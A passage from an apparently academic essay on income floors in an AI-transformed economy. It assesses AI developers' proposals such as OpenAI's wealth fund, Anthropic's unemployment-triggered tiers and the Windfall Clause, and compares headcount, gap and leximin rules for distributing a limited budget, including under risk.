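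The size of the payment also depends on how dangerous AI is. Suppose that compensation values every life at $10 million, somewhat less than the figure US regulators use to decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. Each person would then be owed $100,000 for a 1 per cent risk of death. Invested at 4 per cent, that would yield about $11 a day, which is above the World Bank's highest poverty line. For a 0.01 per cent risk, each person would be owed $1,000, which would yield about 11 cents a day. People's basic needs do not shrink when AI becomes safer, so compensation for risk cannot be the right way to set a floor.

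The higher figure is also unaffordable today. Paying $100,000 to 8.3 billion people would cost $830 trillion, about seven times what the world produces in a year. Basing the payments on what people would accept for bearing the risk would give the most money to those who need it least, because the rich usually demand more than the poor for the same risk.

Bostrom and colleagues' second argument, which they call epsilon-magnanimity after the mathematical symbol for a very small quantity, does support a floor. In an extremely rich world, a decent minimum for everyone would take a tiny fraction of total resources, so even people who care only slightly about others could provide it. Such a future would suit many people's present wishes. It would also suit decision-makers who are unsure what morality requires, because they could satisfy a possible duty to the poor at almost no cost. The argument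 shows why a floor would be good, but not that AI developers in particular owe it, and it is weakest now, while money is still scarce.

They also suggest sharing the gains from AI as a form of insurance. While nobody knows who will win from AI, most people should prefer a scheme that shares the gains, because an extra dollar matters more to somebody who has lost everything than to a billionaire. This argument could justify a floor, and perhaps much more equality than a floor would provide. But the leading companies and countries know more about their prospects than they did when the paper first appeared in 2016, so they have less reason to join.

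### Access to AI

OpenAI's first detailed proposal for a minimum was about access to AI, the kind of product it makes. In *To get AI right, it should be a right*, Lehane (2025), the company's head of policy, wrote that everyone has a "Right to AI", which should begin with "a strong baseline for everyone". He compared AI to electricity and clean water. The baseline would be useful, free tools, and he expressly excluded unrestricted access to the most advanced systems. He wanted the tools to keep improving, so this floor would rise over time.

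The currency and coverage are clear enough, but "useful" leaves the level open. A student might find a free chatbot that answers ten questions a day useful, while somebody running a business with it would find it useless. Lehane points out that most of OpenAI's users already use its free tiers, though the company could withdraw them. He leaves much of the remaining work to governments, including AI education and faster planning for power stations and data centres.

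OpenAI repeated the idea in its industrial policy paper of April 2026. According to The Decoder's *Less work, equal pay*, the paper compares spreading AI to campaigns for literacy and rural electricity, and calls for "free or low-cost" options. "Low-cost" weakens the baseline, because even a small monthly fee can exclude someone living on $3.00 a day. Salvaggio (2026), in *OpenAI’s New ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’ is a Policymercial*, objected that governments would be subsidising access to a product that OpenAI sells. He also noted that OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, a California bill that included public computing power for researchers, start-ups and community groups. This is only weak evidence against the company's sincerity, because the bill was mainly about safety rules, which OpenAI could have disliked while supporting public computing.

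In a 2024 podcast interview, Altman suggested "universal basic compute", under which everyone would own a share of the computing power behind a future model and could use it, sell it or give it away. By June 2026, Altman and Pachocki were instead aiming to give everyone on Earth "a personal AGI". They do not set a date or explain who would pay, beyond proposing to make advanced AI abundant and affordable.

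A share of computing power is a better unit for a floor than a personal AGI, because two people could each have "a personal AGI" even if one ran for ten minutes a day on shared hardware and the other ran as a thousand copies around the clock. The promise would need to guarantee a quantity of use at a given quality, and to reach people without an internet connection. The International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for communications, estimated that 2.2 billion people were offline in 2025. Electricity, a network and a phone may be the expensive part of the floor for them.

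### OpenAI's wealth fund and safety net

In the April paper, OpenAI also suggests a Public Wealth Fund, which would invest in AI companies and other businesses and could pay its returns directly to citizens. The fund would give "every citizen" a stake in AI-driven growth, according to a passage that Gardels quotes. OpenAI says policymakers and AI companies "should work together to determine" how to supply the initial money.

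A stake in the fund would not guarantee a floor, because citizens would receive whatever the fund earned. That could be very little after a stock-market crash, possibly when they needed it most. Salvaggio complains that such a fund links social programmes to the AI industry's success. The fund would also have to be large. At a return of 4 per cent, paying $3.00 a day requires $27,375 of investments per person, or about $9 trillion for the population of the United States. For the world, it requires $227 trillion, roughly twice the world's yearly output.

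Altman had described a more generous version in his 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*. Each year, large companies would hand over shares worth 2.5 per cent of their market value, and private landowners would pay a similar tax. Citizens would receive the proceeds directly, without waiting for a fund to build up. He estimated that this could give each of 250 million American adults about $13,500 a year within a decade. The total, about $3.4 trillion a year, is eleven times the estimated cost of cutting extreme poverty worldwide to 1 per cent. Divided among everyone on Earth, it would come to about $1.11 a day each.

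OpenAI's other main proposal is a safety net that expands automatically. Its *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* first calls for existing American programmes, such as unemployment insurance and food assistance, to work properly. Extra cash, training and wage insurance would begin when disruption from AI passed a set level. The Decoder reports that this extra support would end once conditions stabilised.

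The trigger measures the whole economy rather than each person's circumstances, which a floor depends on. A translator who lost her work to AI while total employment was healthy would get only the permanent programmes, although her rent would be the same as in a crisis. Even in a crisis, the extra support could end before she found work. The trigger is sensible as an emergency measure because people would not have to wait for legislators to act, but any guarantee would have to come from the permanent programmes.

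OpenAI has not committed itself to any of this. Its *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls the ideas "intentionally early and exploratory" and invites others to challenge them. By June, OpenAI had received more than 400 responses. The OpenAI policy agenda of the same month goes slightly further and commits the company to work with policymakers on measures that include public wealth funds and adaptive safety nets.

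### Anthropic's tiers

Anthropic published two documents on the subject in June 2026. In his essay, Amodei wrote that if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour on a large scale, a significant part of the workforce will probably need long-term income support. He mentioned universal capital accounts and a universal basic income financed by taxes on relevant companies or capital gains. He thinks finding meaning and purpose without a job is the more important problem, but that policy cannot directly solve it.

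Anthropic's Economic Policy Framework (2026) has more detail. It ties its proposals to the American unemployment rate, which was 4.3 per cent at the time, according to Fortune (2026).

- **About 5 per cent.** Every American would get a capital account, with children, young workers and people in exposed occupations first. Shares in AI companies could help to fund the accounts.
- **About 10 per cent.** Unemployment insurance would last longer, and some people without work would receive monthly payments to keep up their access to food, housing and health care.
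- **Above historical peaks.** Payments would reach more people, and the government might add a basic income or a sovereign wealth fund.

The capital accounts are not a floor. Anthropic acknowledges that they grow slowly and cannot make up for a permanent job loss that happens soon. Holders could also reasonably withdraw money for retraining or moving house, but someone who retrains for a job that AI then takes over would have already spent the account. The research group Epoch AI describes a stricter version, universal basic capital, in which people live off the dividends and the government may restrict sales of the shares. This protects people from losing everything but stops them from using the money when they most need it.

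The monthly payments come closer, since they are for specific basic needs. But in the second tier they go to displaced workers who have used up their unemployment insurance and to new workers who can document a long job search. A woman who has spent ten years caring for a disabled parent might meet neither condition. The third tier would extend eligibility to underemployed workers and people who never qualified for unemployment insurance.

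That tier is also where the framework uses the word "floor". Unemployment benefits normally depend on past wages. If they replaced half of past pay, a worker who had earned $6,000 a month would get $3,000, and one who had earned $2,000 would get $1,000. Anthropic argues that this link becomes hard to justify after years of unemployment, and that benefits should converge on a common floor. It sets no amount, describes basic income only as a candidate for further research, and is "not yet ready to advocate specific policies" for this tier.

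Anthropic has been more direct than OpenAI about who pays. It wrote that if AI companies make transformative returns, "they have an obligation to ensure those returns are broadly shared", and that it is ready to pay its fair share. This accepts a duty well beyond the UN principles, although the duty depends on the company's future income and nobody has defined a fair share. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* also commits $350 million of the company's own money, with $200 million for research and policy trials and $150 million for a fellowship programme, but neither gives anybody a guaranteed income.

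According to the same page, voluntary action cannot replace a government response that holds all companies to one standard. This argument serves Anthropic's interests, but it is still sound. If only one developer paid for a floor, it would have higher costs than its competitors and might lose the business that was supposed to fund the floor.

### Income for everyone

Elon Musk, whose companies also develop AI, has made the most generous-sounding forecast. At a technology conference in Paris in 2024, he predicted that AI and robots would probably leave nobody needing a job, and that people would have a "universal high income" instead of a basic one. He gave no amount and did not explain who would pay. His forecast commits nobody to providing that income. It also seems to assume that abundance will reach people by itself, but a person with no wage, shares or benefits couldn't buy even cheap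 goods.

The clearest call for a worldwide income floor comes from a campaign, *The AI Pledge for Humanity*, which has more than 1,000 signers, including the economist Vernon Smith and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It asks for a permanent, unconditional income for all that grows with productivity and is "enough to live", so that people can refuse bad jobs and leave abusive homes. This aim is close to Shue's concern with coercion and to the idea that having enough means freedom from duress.

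Its justification is that AI learned from everybody's words, pictures and discoveries, so everybody should share in the proceeds. Like the argument from risk, this supports a share more clearly than a floor. A prolific writer has contributed more training data than a herder who has never been online, so payment by contribution would favour the writer. The signers' better argument is that AI rests on knowledge inherited from earlier generations, to which no living person has a special claim. But equal shares of an inheritance could still be too small to live on, so guaranteeing "enough to live" requires a separate argument based on need.

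The signers promise to invest "meaningfully" from any earnings related to AI in cash-transfer programmes and in the campaign for a basic income. They do not promise to pay the income themselves. This is realistic for private individuals, but it makes the floor depend on governments that have not signed any pledge.

Under the Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute proposed in 2020, an AI developer would sign a legally binding commitment to donate part of its profits if they became extraordinarily large, for example more than 1 per cent of world output. Agreeing in advance should be easy, because a company would be promising money it will probably never earn, and its reputation would improve immediately.

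One per cent of world output is now about $1.16 trillion a year, far more than any company has ever earned. If a developer made twice that and gave away a fifth of the amount above 1 per cent, it would donate $232 billion, about three-quarters of the yearly cost of nearly ending extreme poverty at the old line of $2.15 a day. It would donate nothing if it earned less than 1 per cent, so the clause shares a windfall without guaranteeing anyone a minimum. OpenAI had a comparable arrangement from 2019, when it capped its investors' profits and assigned the excess to its nonprofit, but it dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025.

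### Which proposals are floors, and for whom

| Proposal | Currency | Level | Who is covered | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right to AI | AI tools | "useful" | everyone | companies' free tiers, with government support |
| Personal AGI | AI systems | one each | everyone on Earth | not stated |
| Public Wealth Fund | investment returns | whatever it earns | citizens | undecided |
| OpenAI's expanding safety net | cash, training, wage insurance | not stated | people in the United States | government |
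| Anthropic's capital accounts | shares and savings | not stated | Americans | government, perhaps with AI companies' shares |
| Anthropic's basic-needs payments | income | food, housing and health care | eligible people without work in the United States | government |
| Universal high income | income | "high" | everyone | not stated |
| AI Pledge | income | "enough to live" | everyone | not settled; signers fund trials and campaigning |
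| Windfall Clause | donations | depends on profits | humanity in general | companies that sign |

The Right to AI, the personal AGI and the AI Pledge each describe a floor for everyone, but nobody is obliged to provide it. The US government is the obvious provider of Anthropic's basic-needs payments, although they exclude some Americans and all non-Americans. No proposal combines a stated level, worldwide coverage and somebody who has agreed to pay.

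Limiting the proposals to the United States excludes more people than any other restriction in them. The country has about 4 per cent of the world's population and very few of the 811 million people in extreme poverty. Both companies acknowledge the problem. OpenAI wrote that the solutions "must ultimately be global". Anthropic intends its principles to apply worldwide and says it began with the United States because its headquarters are there and Americans use Claude the most.

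A global floor would need money to cross borders, and the companies' proposals for income do not include such transfers. There is a reasonable case for starting with national programmes, because governments can collect taxes and already have lists of who is entitled to what, while no world authority has such powers or records. But the taxes that would pay for these programmes fall on AI companies and their shareholders, who are concentrated in a few countries. Malawi, for example, could adopt every measure in Anthropic's framework and still have no large AI company to tax.

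Amodei comes nearest when he discusses foreign policy. He wants democracies to form a coalition that shares chips and the economic benefits of AI, and he hopes coordinated programmes would bring some of those benefits to developing countries. The coalition would deny chips to adversaries and put countries that stay outside at a disadvantage, in the hope that the whole world would eventually join. Until then, people under governments that refuse to join would lose some of the benefits, although most of them had no say in the decision. This may be a defensible way to prevent AI from strengthening dictatorships, but it is hard to combine with a guarantee to every person because it uses access to the benefits as an incentive to join.

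### The OpenAI Foundation's $25 billion

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, has made the largest financial commitment of any of these organisations, an initial $25 billion for two programmes, one on curing diseases and one on resilience to AI's risks. It separately committed $50 million to nonprofits working on innovation and the public good.

Cutting extreme poverty worldwide to 1 per cent, at the old poverty line of $2.15 a day, would cost an estimated $304 billion a year. The whole $25 billion would cover 30 days. The cost at the current line of $3.00 is about $500 billion a year, so the money would last 18 days. If the Foundation instead invested the $25 billion at 4 per cent and spent only the return, it would have $1 billion a year, about a third of 1 per cent of the cost at the lower line. The Foundation also owns a large stake in OpenAI, and the stake was worth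 about $130 billion at the restructuring in October 2025. Selling all of it then would have paid for about five months at the lower line.

The comparison is a little unfair to the Foundation, which never offered the money as an income floor. A cure for a common disease could do more for poor people than a month of cash, if they can get the treatment. But even a very large charitable gift is much smaller than the yearly cost of the lowest worldwide floor. Governments can afford that cost much more easily, and a developer could pay its part through taxes.

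## What to do when not everyone can reach the floor

Whoever pays for a floor will probably not have enough money at first to bring everyone up to it. The formula for the floor, x(i) ≥ t for every person i, does not help decide whom to raise first. It only distinguishes a kept promise from a broken one, and the promise is broken whether one person is below the floor or eight billion are. Until the provider can raise everyone, it needs another rule to rank outcomes in which some people remain below the floor.

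### Three rules for a limited budget

Under the headcount rule, the better outcome is the one in which more people are at or above the threshold. The rule ranks outcomes by

H(x) = the number of people with x(i) ≥ t,

and a higher number is better. Under the gap rule, the better outcome is the one with the smaller total shortfall:

G(x) = the sum over all people of max(0, t − x(i)).

Sahoo and colleagues' payment algorithm minimises the average of this shortfall. A provider could instead give priority to the worst off by using a rule economists call leximin. The provider would compare the lowest level in each outcome, min x(i), and choose the outcome where it is higher. If the lowest levels were equal, the provider would compare the second-lowest, and so on.

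Suppose the floor is 10, five people are at 2, 6, 8, 9 and 30, and the provider has three units to give.

| Use of the three units | Levels afterwards | People with enough | Total shortfall | Lowest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None given yet | 2, 6, 8, 9, 30 | 1 | 15 | 2 |
| Two to the person at 8, one to the person at 9 | 2, 6, 10, 10, 30 | 3 | 12 | 2 |
| Three to the person at 6 | 2, 9, 8, 9, 30 | 1 | 12 | 2 |
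| Three to the person at 2 | 5, 6, 8, 9, 30 | 1 | 12 | 5 |

Under the headcount rule, the three units go to the people at 8 and 9, because nobody else can reach 10 with three units. The gap rule ranks all uses below the floor equally, since each unit reduces the total shortfall by one whoever gets it. Under priority to the worst off, all three units go to the person at 2, who moves up to 5.

A provider that followed the headcount rule would have a strong incentive to help the people below the floor who need it least. For the cost of raising one person from $1.00 to $3.00 a day, it could raise twenty people from $2.90. Even taking from the poorest can count as an improvement under this rule. Alcantud, Mariotti and Veneziani (2022), in *Sufficientarianism*, give an example on a scale from 0 to 1 with the threshold at one half. One person has 3/8 and another has 1/4. Transferring the poorer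 person's whole 1/4 to the richer one leaves the poorer with 0 and the richer with 5/8, which is better under the headcount rule because one of them now has enough.

Philosophers call this the inverted priority objection. In *Enough Is Too Much*, Knight considers it a serious problem for Frankfurt's original view but not for most sufficientarians today, who also want to bring people as close to the threshold as possible. Basili and colleagues note that some defenders of sufficiency reject headcounts as a guide to redistribution.

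Still, the headcount rule is right in some emergencies. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, 2024) describes ten people who each need five units of food or medicine to survive, but there are only forty units. If everyone gets four, everyone dies. If eight people get five each, those eight survive, and choosing them by a fair draw would give each person an 80 per cent chance of survival. The total shortfall is ten units either way, so the gap rule ranks the two plans equally. Giving priority to the worst off, measured by the units each person receives, favours the equal split, under which everyone dies.

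Counting how many people reach the floor suits goods that only work in full, such as a course of treatment or the right to vote. Four-fifths of a dose is worth nothing to the patient. For income, food and most capabilities, a person who gets closer to the floor is better off even without reaching it, since $2.90 a day is worth nearly as much as $3.00.

A weighted gap rule avoids the worst results of all three. One such rule minimizes the sum of the squared shortfalls, which gives large shortfalls extra weight. The starting total is then 64 + 16 + 4 + 1 = 85. Helping the people at 8 and 9 reduces it to 80, while giving everything to the person at 2 reduces it to 46. But the worst-off person does not have absolute priority. If an illness meant that the same money could raise that person by only 0.1, but could raise the person at 6 by 4, the weighted rule would help the person at 6, while leximin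 would still help the worst-off person.

### What a person must accept to count heads

Chambers and Ye worked out which principles lead to the headcount rule. They proved that a ranking of outcomes depends only on how many people have enough if and only if it satisfies four axioms:

1. Weak order: the ranking can compare any two outcomes, and if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
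2. Symmetry: it makes no difference which person has which share.
3. Separability: people who have the same in both outcomes do not affect the comparison.
4. Sufficientarian judgment: starting from equal shares for everyone, if a change to Alice's share makes society worse, no change to Bob's share can then make it better.

The axioms together imply a threshold, although none of them contains one. Suppose a ranking recognised three levels of life: good, middling and bad. Everyone starts at middling, and then Alice falls to bad. Society is now worse, so by the fourth axiom, raising Bob from middling to good cannot improve it. But by separability, the value of Bob's gain does not depend on Alice's level, and good ranks above middling, so raising him must be an improvement. Because of this contradiction, the ranking can have at most two levels, which one can call "enough" and "not enough", and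 by symmetry only the number of people at each can matter.

A critic of headcounts should reject the fourth axiom. In Chambers and Ye's example, two people start at 5 and one falls to 0. The axiom forbids calling it progress when the other rises to 7. That seems to protect the worst off when the second person is rich, but the axiom also applies when both are in need. Suppose the floor is 10, two people are at 6, and one falls to 2. Anyone who regards this as a loss must then deny that raising the other person from 6 to 10 would help at all. The axiom leads to the headcount rule, which avoids this difficulty only because it ignores how far people are below the floor and so does not count the fall from 6 to 2 as a loss.

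Chambers and Ye also consider a weaker axiom, under which Bob's gain can be an improvement but can never fully make up for Alice's loss. In a society of two people, this axiom and the other three lead to leximin, though on a welfare scale derived from the ranking itself. The gap rule violates even the weaker axiom. If the floor is 10 and two people are at 8, and one falls to 7 while the other rises to 10, the total shortfall drops from 4 to 3, so under the gap rule the gain more than makes up for the loss.

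The other axioms are harder to give up, and the gap rule and leximin satisfy them too. Egalitarians may reject separability, since for them the value of a gain can depend on what everybody else has. Adler, Bossert and colleagues (2025), in *Ex post approaches to prioritarianism and sufficientarianism*, defend separability by arguing that discovering Cleopatra had led a miserable life should not change which policies are best today. This argument is convincing when the other people are dead, but less convincing when they are neighbours.

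Alcantud and colleagues derive the headcount rule differently, from four axioms. One, which is strongly egalitarian, requires that there be a welfare level such that it is never worth pushing one person below it to raise everyone else above it. Under another, raising someone to the highest possible level can never count against an outcome, however small the gain and whatever others have lost. The other two are separability and a requirement that more welfare for some people and less for nobody is never worse. The resulting rule is egalitarian at the threshold but very tolerant of inequality elsewhere. Alcantud and colleagues do not recommend it, and they point out that anyone who finds one of the axioms unacceptable has a reason to reject it.

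Bossert, Cato and Kamaga (2021), in *Thresholds, critical levels, and generalized sufficientarian principles*, work with a different family of rules, which rank outcomes first by total shortfall, sometimes weighted, and use gains above the threshold only to break ties. If four people are at 10 and a fifth rises from 30 to 40, the headcount and gap rules rank the two outcomes equally, but these rules rank the second higher. They give absolute priority to people below the floor while still giving some value to gains above it.

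### How a minimum can become a maximum

Widerquist (2010), in *How the Sufficiency Minimum Becomes a Social Maximum*, argues that if people below a floor get absolute priority, nobody is likely to keep anything above it. Rare diseases and accidents that are hard to prevent will always push some people below the threshold. If small benefits above the threshold count for nothing when the alternative is to relieve suffering below it, society has to use all its spare resources on harder and harder cases. This conflicts with how governments and developers often present a floor, as a modest aim that leaves people free to enjoy whatever they have above it.

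In an invented example, the floor is 10 units, a thousand healthy people have 12 each, and a rare disease leaves one more person with 4. The healthy people together have 2,000 units above the floor.

| Spending on the patient | Patient's level | Cost per unit gained | Spare units left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | – | 2,000 |
| First 500 | 6 | 250 | 1,500 |
| Next 700 | 7 | 700 | 800 |
| Last 800 | 7.5 | 1,600 | 0 |

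Everyone else is now at exactly 10, and the patient is still below the floor. Growth doesn't solve the problem unless it brings a cure, because a richer society could also spend more on the patient. AI could help by making cures cheap, but it could also make matters worse by producing many expensive treatments that each help a little.

Widerquist's argument applies much more to some kinds of floor than to others. If N people need at most t each, an income floor cannot cost more than N × t plus the cost of running the programme. The cost of guaranteeing everyone a set amount of computing power is limited in the same way. But no sum is certain to bring everyone up to a given level of health or welfare, because some conditions have no cure. The argument therefore applies more to the developers' grander phrases, such as OpenAI's "excellent life" for everyone, than to a cash payment.

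Knight argues more broadly that giving the floor absolute priority is excessive. He sets the threshold at 100 and describes four choices. In the third, the "saints" have worked hard in useful jobs, while the equally talented "sinners" have chosen not to work. Knight stipulates that the saints deserve 200 and the sinners 90.

| What absolute priority disregards | Option it rejects | Option it requires |
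|---|---|---|
| Size of the benefit | 200, 99 | 100, 100 |
| Number of people who benefit | ten people at 200, one at 99 | all eleven at 100 |
| Responsibility and desert | saints at 200, sinners at 99 | saints at 100, sinners at 200 |
| Distribution above the threshold | 200, 200, 99 | 300, 100, 100 |

The first two cases are difficult for anyone who defends absolute priority. In the second, even if the ten people were ten billion, they would all have to give up half of what they have so that one person could rise by a single unit. Crisp replies that only benefits that are more than trivial have priority. But Knight answers that this creates a second threshold, at which a tiny increase in the size of a benefit changes its weight from almost nothing to more than that of any gain above the floor.

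Knight's case about desert is weaker against a promised floor, because a developer that promises something to everyone has not made an exception for lazy people. The case also gets much of its force from its numbers. The sinners end up with 200, twice as much as the saints, but most actual floors would bring them up only to 100.

His airport example is more realistic. A new terminal would give ten million passengers a year only shorter queues and more pleasant surroundings. Building it would probably cause a few serious injuries, while repairing the old one would cause none. Most people think building it is permissible, but absolute priority rules it out because no amount of convenience can justify pushing even one builder below the floor. A society that followed this rule would have to stop many ordinary activities, including a lot of driving.

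### Weighted priority and feasible floors

Knight's remedy is to give people below the threshold extra weight instead of absolute priority. Suppose each unit below the threshold counts w times as much as a unit above it. In the first case, the option with 200 and 99 has 100 units above the threshold and 199 below it, so its value is 100 + 199w. The option with 100 and 100 is worth 200w, which is greater only if w is more than 100. A weight of 101 would favor the second option by 20,200 to 20,199, so the weight has to be moderate for the answer to be sensible.

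Weighting also limits the spending on the patient with the rare disease. At a weight of 300, society would spend the first 500 units, at 250 per unit gained, and refuse to spend the next 700. The patient would stay at 6, and the thousand others would share the remaining 1,500. This seems a reasonable compromise, but somebody has to choose the weight as well as the threshold, and Knight admits that absolute priority has the advantage of not needing a weight. A bigger problem for a developer is that weighted priority allows someone to stay below the floor when raising them would take too much spending, so it can guide spending but can't guarantee the floor to every person.

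A feasible floor keeps the guarantee but promises less. The provider sets a limit B on what it will spend on any one person. Write m(i, B) for the highest level that person i can reach with that much help. The promise is then

for every person i, x(i) ≥ min(t, m(i, B)).

With B at 500, the patient is guaranteed a level of 6, and everyone who can reach 10 for less is guaranteed 10. The total cost cannot exceed N × B. Public health systems already make similar decisions when they refuse to pay for very expensive drugs. Knight cites the philosopher John Rawls's remark that a society's other essential expenses limit what it spends on health. Shue's "standard threats" have a similar effect, because they include only threats that society can remedy.

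A feasible floor is the best reply to Widerquist, but it is open to abuse because a provider can make almost any promise feasible by setting the limit B very low. To guard against this, the provider would have to publish B along with the threshold and use the same B for everyone, so that people who are expensive to help can see what they are owed.

### Floors for groups

A provider may also want to measure the floor for groups, since a few individuals will always have unusual problems. Hertweck and colleagues suggest something similar for maximin, the rule of making the worst-off person as well off as possible. They propose measuring the average level of the worst-off 5 per cent, so that a single outlier doesn't determine the result. Applied to a floor, this would require the average of that group to be at least t. The promise would be much easier to keep, but it could be met while some people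 remained below the floor. If t is 10 and the five worst-off people in a hundred are at 2, 12, 12, 12 and 12, their average is exactly 10, so the group meets the floor even though one person is at 2.

Comparisons between groups can mislead even more. Many tests of algorithmic fairness, which check whether automated decisions treat groups of people fairly, require some measure to be equal across groups. Hertweck and colleagues adapt this to sufficiency by requiring the share of people above the threshold to be the same in every group. They give an example in which the shares are about equal, but only 1 per cent of the whole population is above the threshold. A town with 600 people in one group and 400 in another would pass the test if six people in the first group and four in the second had enough, even though the other 990 did not.

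The test is still useful as an addition to a floor. In another of their examples, 95 per cent of people have enough, but the remaining 5 per cent all belong to one group. A headcount would not show this discrimination, so a developer that reports how many people its systems have brought up to some level should also report who is still below it.

### Promising a chance or promising a result

So far the provider has known what its choices would lead to, but nobody knows that about advanced AI. Suppose, for illustration, that the floor is 10 and a new system has a 99 per cent chance of bringing everyone to 30 and a 1 per cent chance of leaving everyone at 2. Each person then has a 99 per cent chance of ending up above the floor. A developer could truthfully tell everyone this while taking a 1 per cent risk that all of humanity ends up below it.

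The developer could be making either of two promises. A guarantee of prospects gives each person a good enough chance:

for every person i, the probability that x(i) ≥ t is at least p.

A guarantee of outcomes is about everyone together:

the probability that x(i) ≥ t for every person i is at least p.

The strictest guarantee of outcomes requires everyone to have enough in every possible future. The next table shows three ways a 1 per cent risk could affect a hundred people.

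| How the risk affects people | Each person's chance of having enough | Chance that everyone has enough | Expected number below the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| All fall together or nobody does | 99% | 99% | 1 |
| Each person's risk is independent | 99% | 37% | 1 |
| Exactly one person falls, at random | 99% | 0% | 1 |

All three satisfy a 99 per cent guarantee of prospects, but only the first satisfies a 99 per cent guarantee of outcomes. Many people would still find the first the most frightening, because only it carries a serious chance that everybody loses. Neither kind of guarantee fully captures that risk, so a developer would also need to state how many people could fall below the floor at once.

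Adler and colleagues study how sufficientarians should deal with risk and favour an ex post approach, which measures the shortfalls in each possible future and then averages them by probability. An ex ante approach instead starts from each person's expected level. In the example with a new AI system, that level is 0.99 × 30 + 0.01 × 2 = 29.72, so there is no ex ante shortfall. The expected ex post shortfall is 0.08 per person, since each has a 1 per cent chance of being eight units short. The ex post approach is better for a floor, because a person who ends up at 2 does not have enough, even if the odds were good.

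But combining the ex post approach with absolute priority leads to extreme caution. Suppose that without the new system, everyone is certain to have 10. Everyone's expected level is almost three times higher with the system, but absolute priority rejects it because an expected shortfall of 0.08 is worse than none. It would still reject the system if the chance of failure were one in a billion. Adler and colleagues prove that no ranking can both give absolute priority to avoiding shortfalls and always prefer the option with the higher expected level when everyone faces the same risk. This resembles Widerquist's problem, with tiny risks in place of rare diseases.

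They also prove that no ranking can do all of the following: count every gain as an improvement, including gains above the floor; give absolute priority to people below it; and score each outcome with a number and average the scores by probability. Each level that a person below the floor might have would need its own interval of scores to register gains above the floor. There are uncountably many such levels, but only countably many non-overlapping intervals fit on the number line.

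| Rule | Counts gains above the floor | Small changes never cause sudden jumps | Scores can be averaged over risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headcount | no | no | yes |
| Gap, including weighted versions | no | yes | yes |
| Gap first, then gains above the floor | yes | only on each side of the floor | only on each side of the floor |
| Prioritarianism | yes | yes | yes |

Mathematicians call the absence of sudden jumps continuity. Cato and Chung, in *Welfarism and continuity in ethical theory*, connect it with Aristotle's principle of treating like cases alike. Prioritarianism has all three properties but provides no floor. Among the rules that keep a floor, a weighted gap rule seems the most practical for decisions under risk, though it needs another principle to deal with gains above the floor.

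Many people today do not have enough, which changes the comparison. If a new AI system would lift everyone out of extreme poverty but carried a 1 per cent risk of leaving all of humanity below the line, the expected number of people below it would fall from 811 million to about 83 million, so an expected headcount would favour taking the risk. The gap rule also takes into account how far below the floor people would fall. If people below the floor today are one unit short on average, the rule favours refusing the gamble once a catastrophe would leave everyone more than about ten units short. An income scale cannot measure such a loss, because nobody can be more than $3.00 short of a $3.00 line, even in a disaster that kills them. A floor measured only in money is therefore a poor guide to how much catastrophic risk is acceptable.

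Rules also disagree about whether it matters if people fall together. Adler and colleagues describe Ann and Bob, who each have an even chance of getting 2 or 0. In one version they both get 2 or both get 0, and in the other exactly one of them gets 2. Their ex post rules rank the two versions equally, because each person's own prospects are the same in both. A rule from the economist Marc Fleurbaey ranks the version where they win or lose together higher, because they end up equal.

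Both views leave out how people can help each other after a loss. If one person out of a hundred falls to 2 while the others have 30, raising that person to 10 takes eight units, and the other 99 have 1,980 units to spare between them. A provider that promised to make up any shortfall could turn everyone's 99 per cent chance of reaching 10 into a certainty. If all hundred fall to 2 together, nobody has anything to spare, and the provider is probably ruined too. An insurance fund or a safety net can therefore support a guarantee against scattered losses, such as individual workers losing their jobs to AI, but the only useful promise about a collapse that affects everyone is to make it less likely.

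## What a floor leaves out: inequality above it

A floor permits gaps as large as the one in outcome B, where one person had 950 and another had 10. A developer can promise a floor without accepting the negative thesis, but if that thesis is false, keeping the promise could still leave a serious injustice. If large gaps can weaken the floor, even someone who cares only about the minimum has a reason to care about those gaps.

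### The case for stopping at enough

Frankfurt argued in his 1987 essay that having less than other people is not in itself bad. In his view, a poor person's life is bad because of hunger, cold or fear, which would be just as bad if nobody else were rich. A dentist has far less than a billionaire, but few people would call that a problem for the dentist. Deveaux (2017), in *Re-evaluating Sufficientarianism in Light of Evidence of Inequality’s Harms*, quotes Frankfurt's later remark that people who have much less than others "may nonetheless be doing quite well". Frankfurt also thought that preoccupation with equality is harmful because it leads people to compare incomes instead of asking what they need for the life they want.

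In his essay, Frankfurt uses the example of ten people and forty units of medicine to argue against equalising, since everyone would die if the shares were equal. But most egalitarians value survival as well as equality, so they would also choose the unequal shares that save eight. Because the example concerns people who have too little, it supports the positive thesis but does not help decide how to share a second delivery of medicine once everybody has enough to survive.

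In 1987 Frankfurt wrote that inequality would be of "no moral consequence" in a society where nobody fell short of enough. In *On Inequality* (2015), he wrote more cautiously that it would be of "no special or deliberate concern", which leaves more room to worry about the effects of inequality.

Crisp reached a similar view in 2003 by looking for faults in prioritarianism. He supposed that raising somebody from level 1 to level 2 is worth 100 points, the next step 99, and so on, until the step from 98 to 99 is worth 3. In his example, ten people are very badly off at level 1 and 15,000 are very well off at level 98.

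| Choice | Ten poor people | 15,000 rich people | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relieve the poor people's pain | rise from 1 to 51 | stay at 98 | 37,750 |
| Give the rich people chocolates | stay at 1 | rise from 98 to 99 | 45,000 |

This rule favors the chocolates. A prioritarian could avoid that result by giving less weight to the number of people who benefit when they are already well off. Crisp replied with a case in which fine wine could raise ten rich people from 80 to 82, or 10,000 super-rich people from 90 to 92. If numbers hardly count among the well off, the ten rich people should get the wine, which Crisp found absurd. He concluded that priority for the worse off stops at some threshold. Above it, he thought it plausible to add up the benefits and choose the larger total, so the wine would go to the 10,000.

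Crisp therefore cares how much people above the threshold benefit, but not which of them do. His example is persuasive partly because the super-rich outnumber the rich by a thousand to one, and partly because wine gives nobody power over anyone else. If the choice were which group should control the city's water supply, the gap between them would matter much more.

### Windfalls and burdens

Casal (2007), in *Why sufficiency is not enough*, made the best-known objection to the negative thesis. Even if Frankfurt showed that having enough is very important, it does not follow that the distribution of everything else is unimportant.

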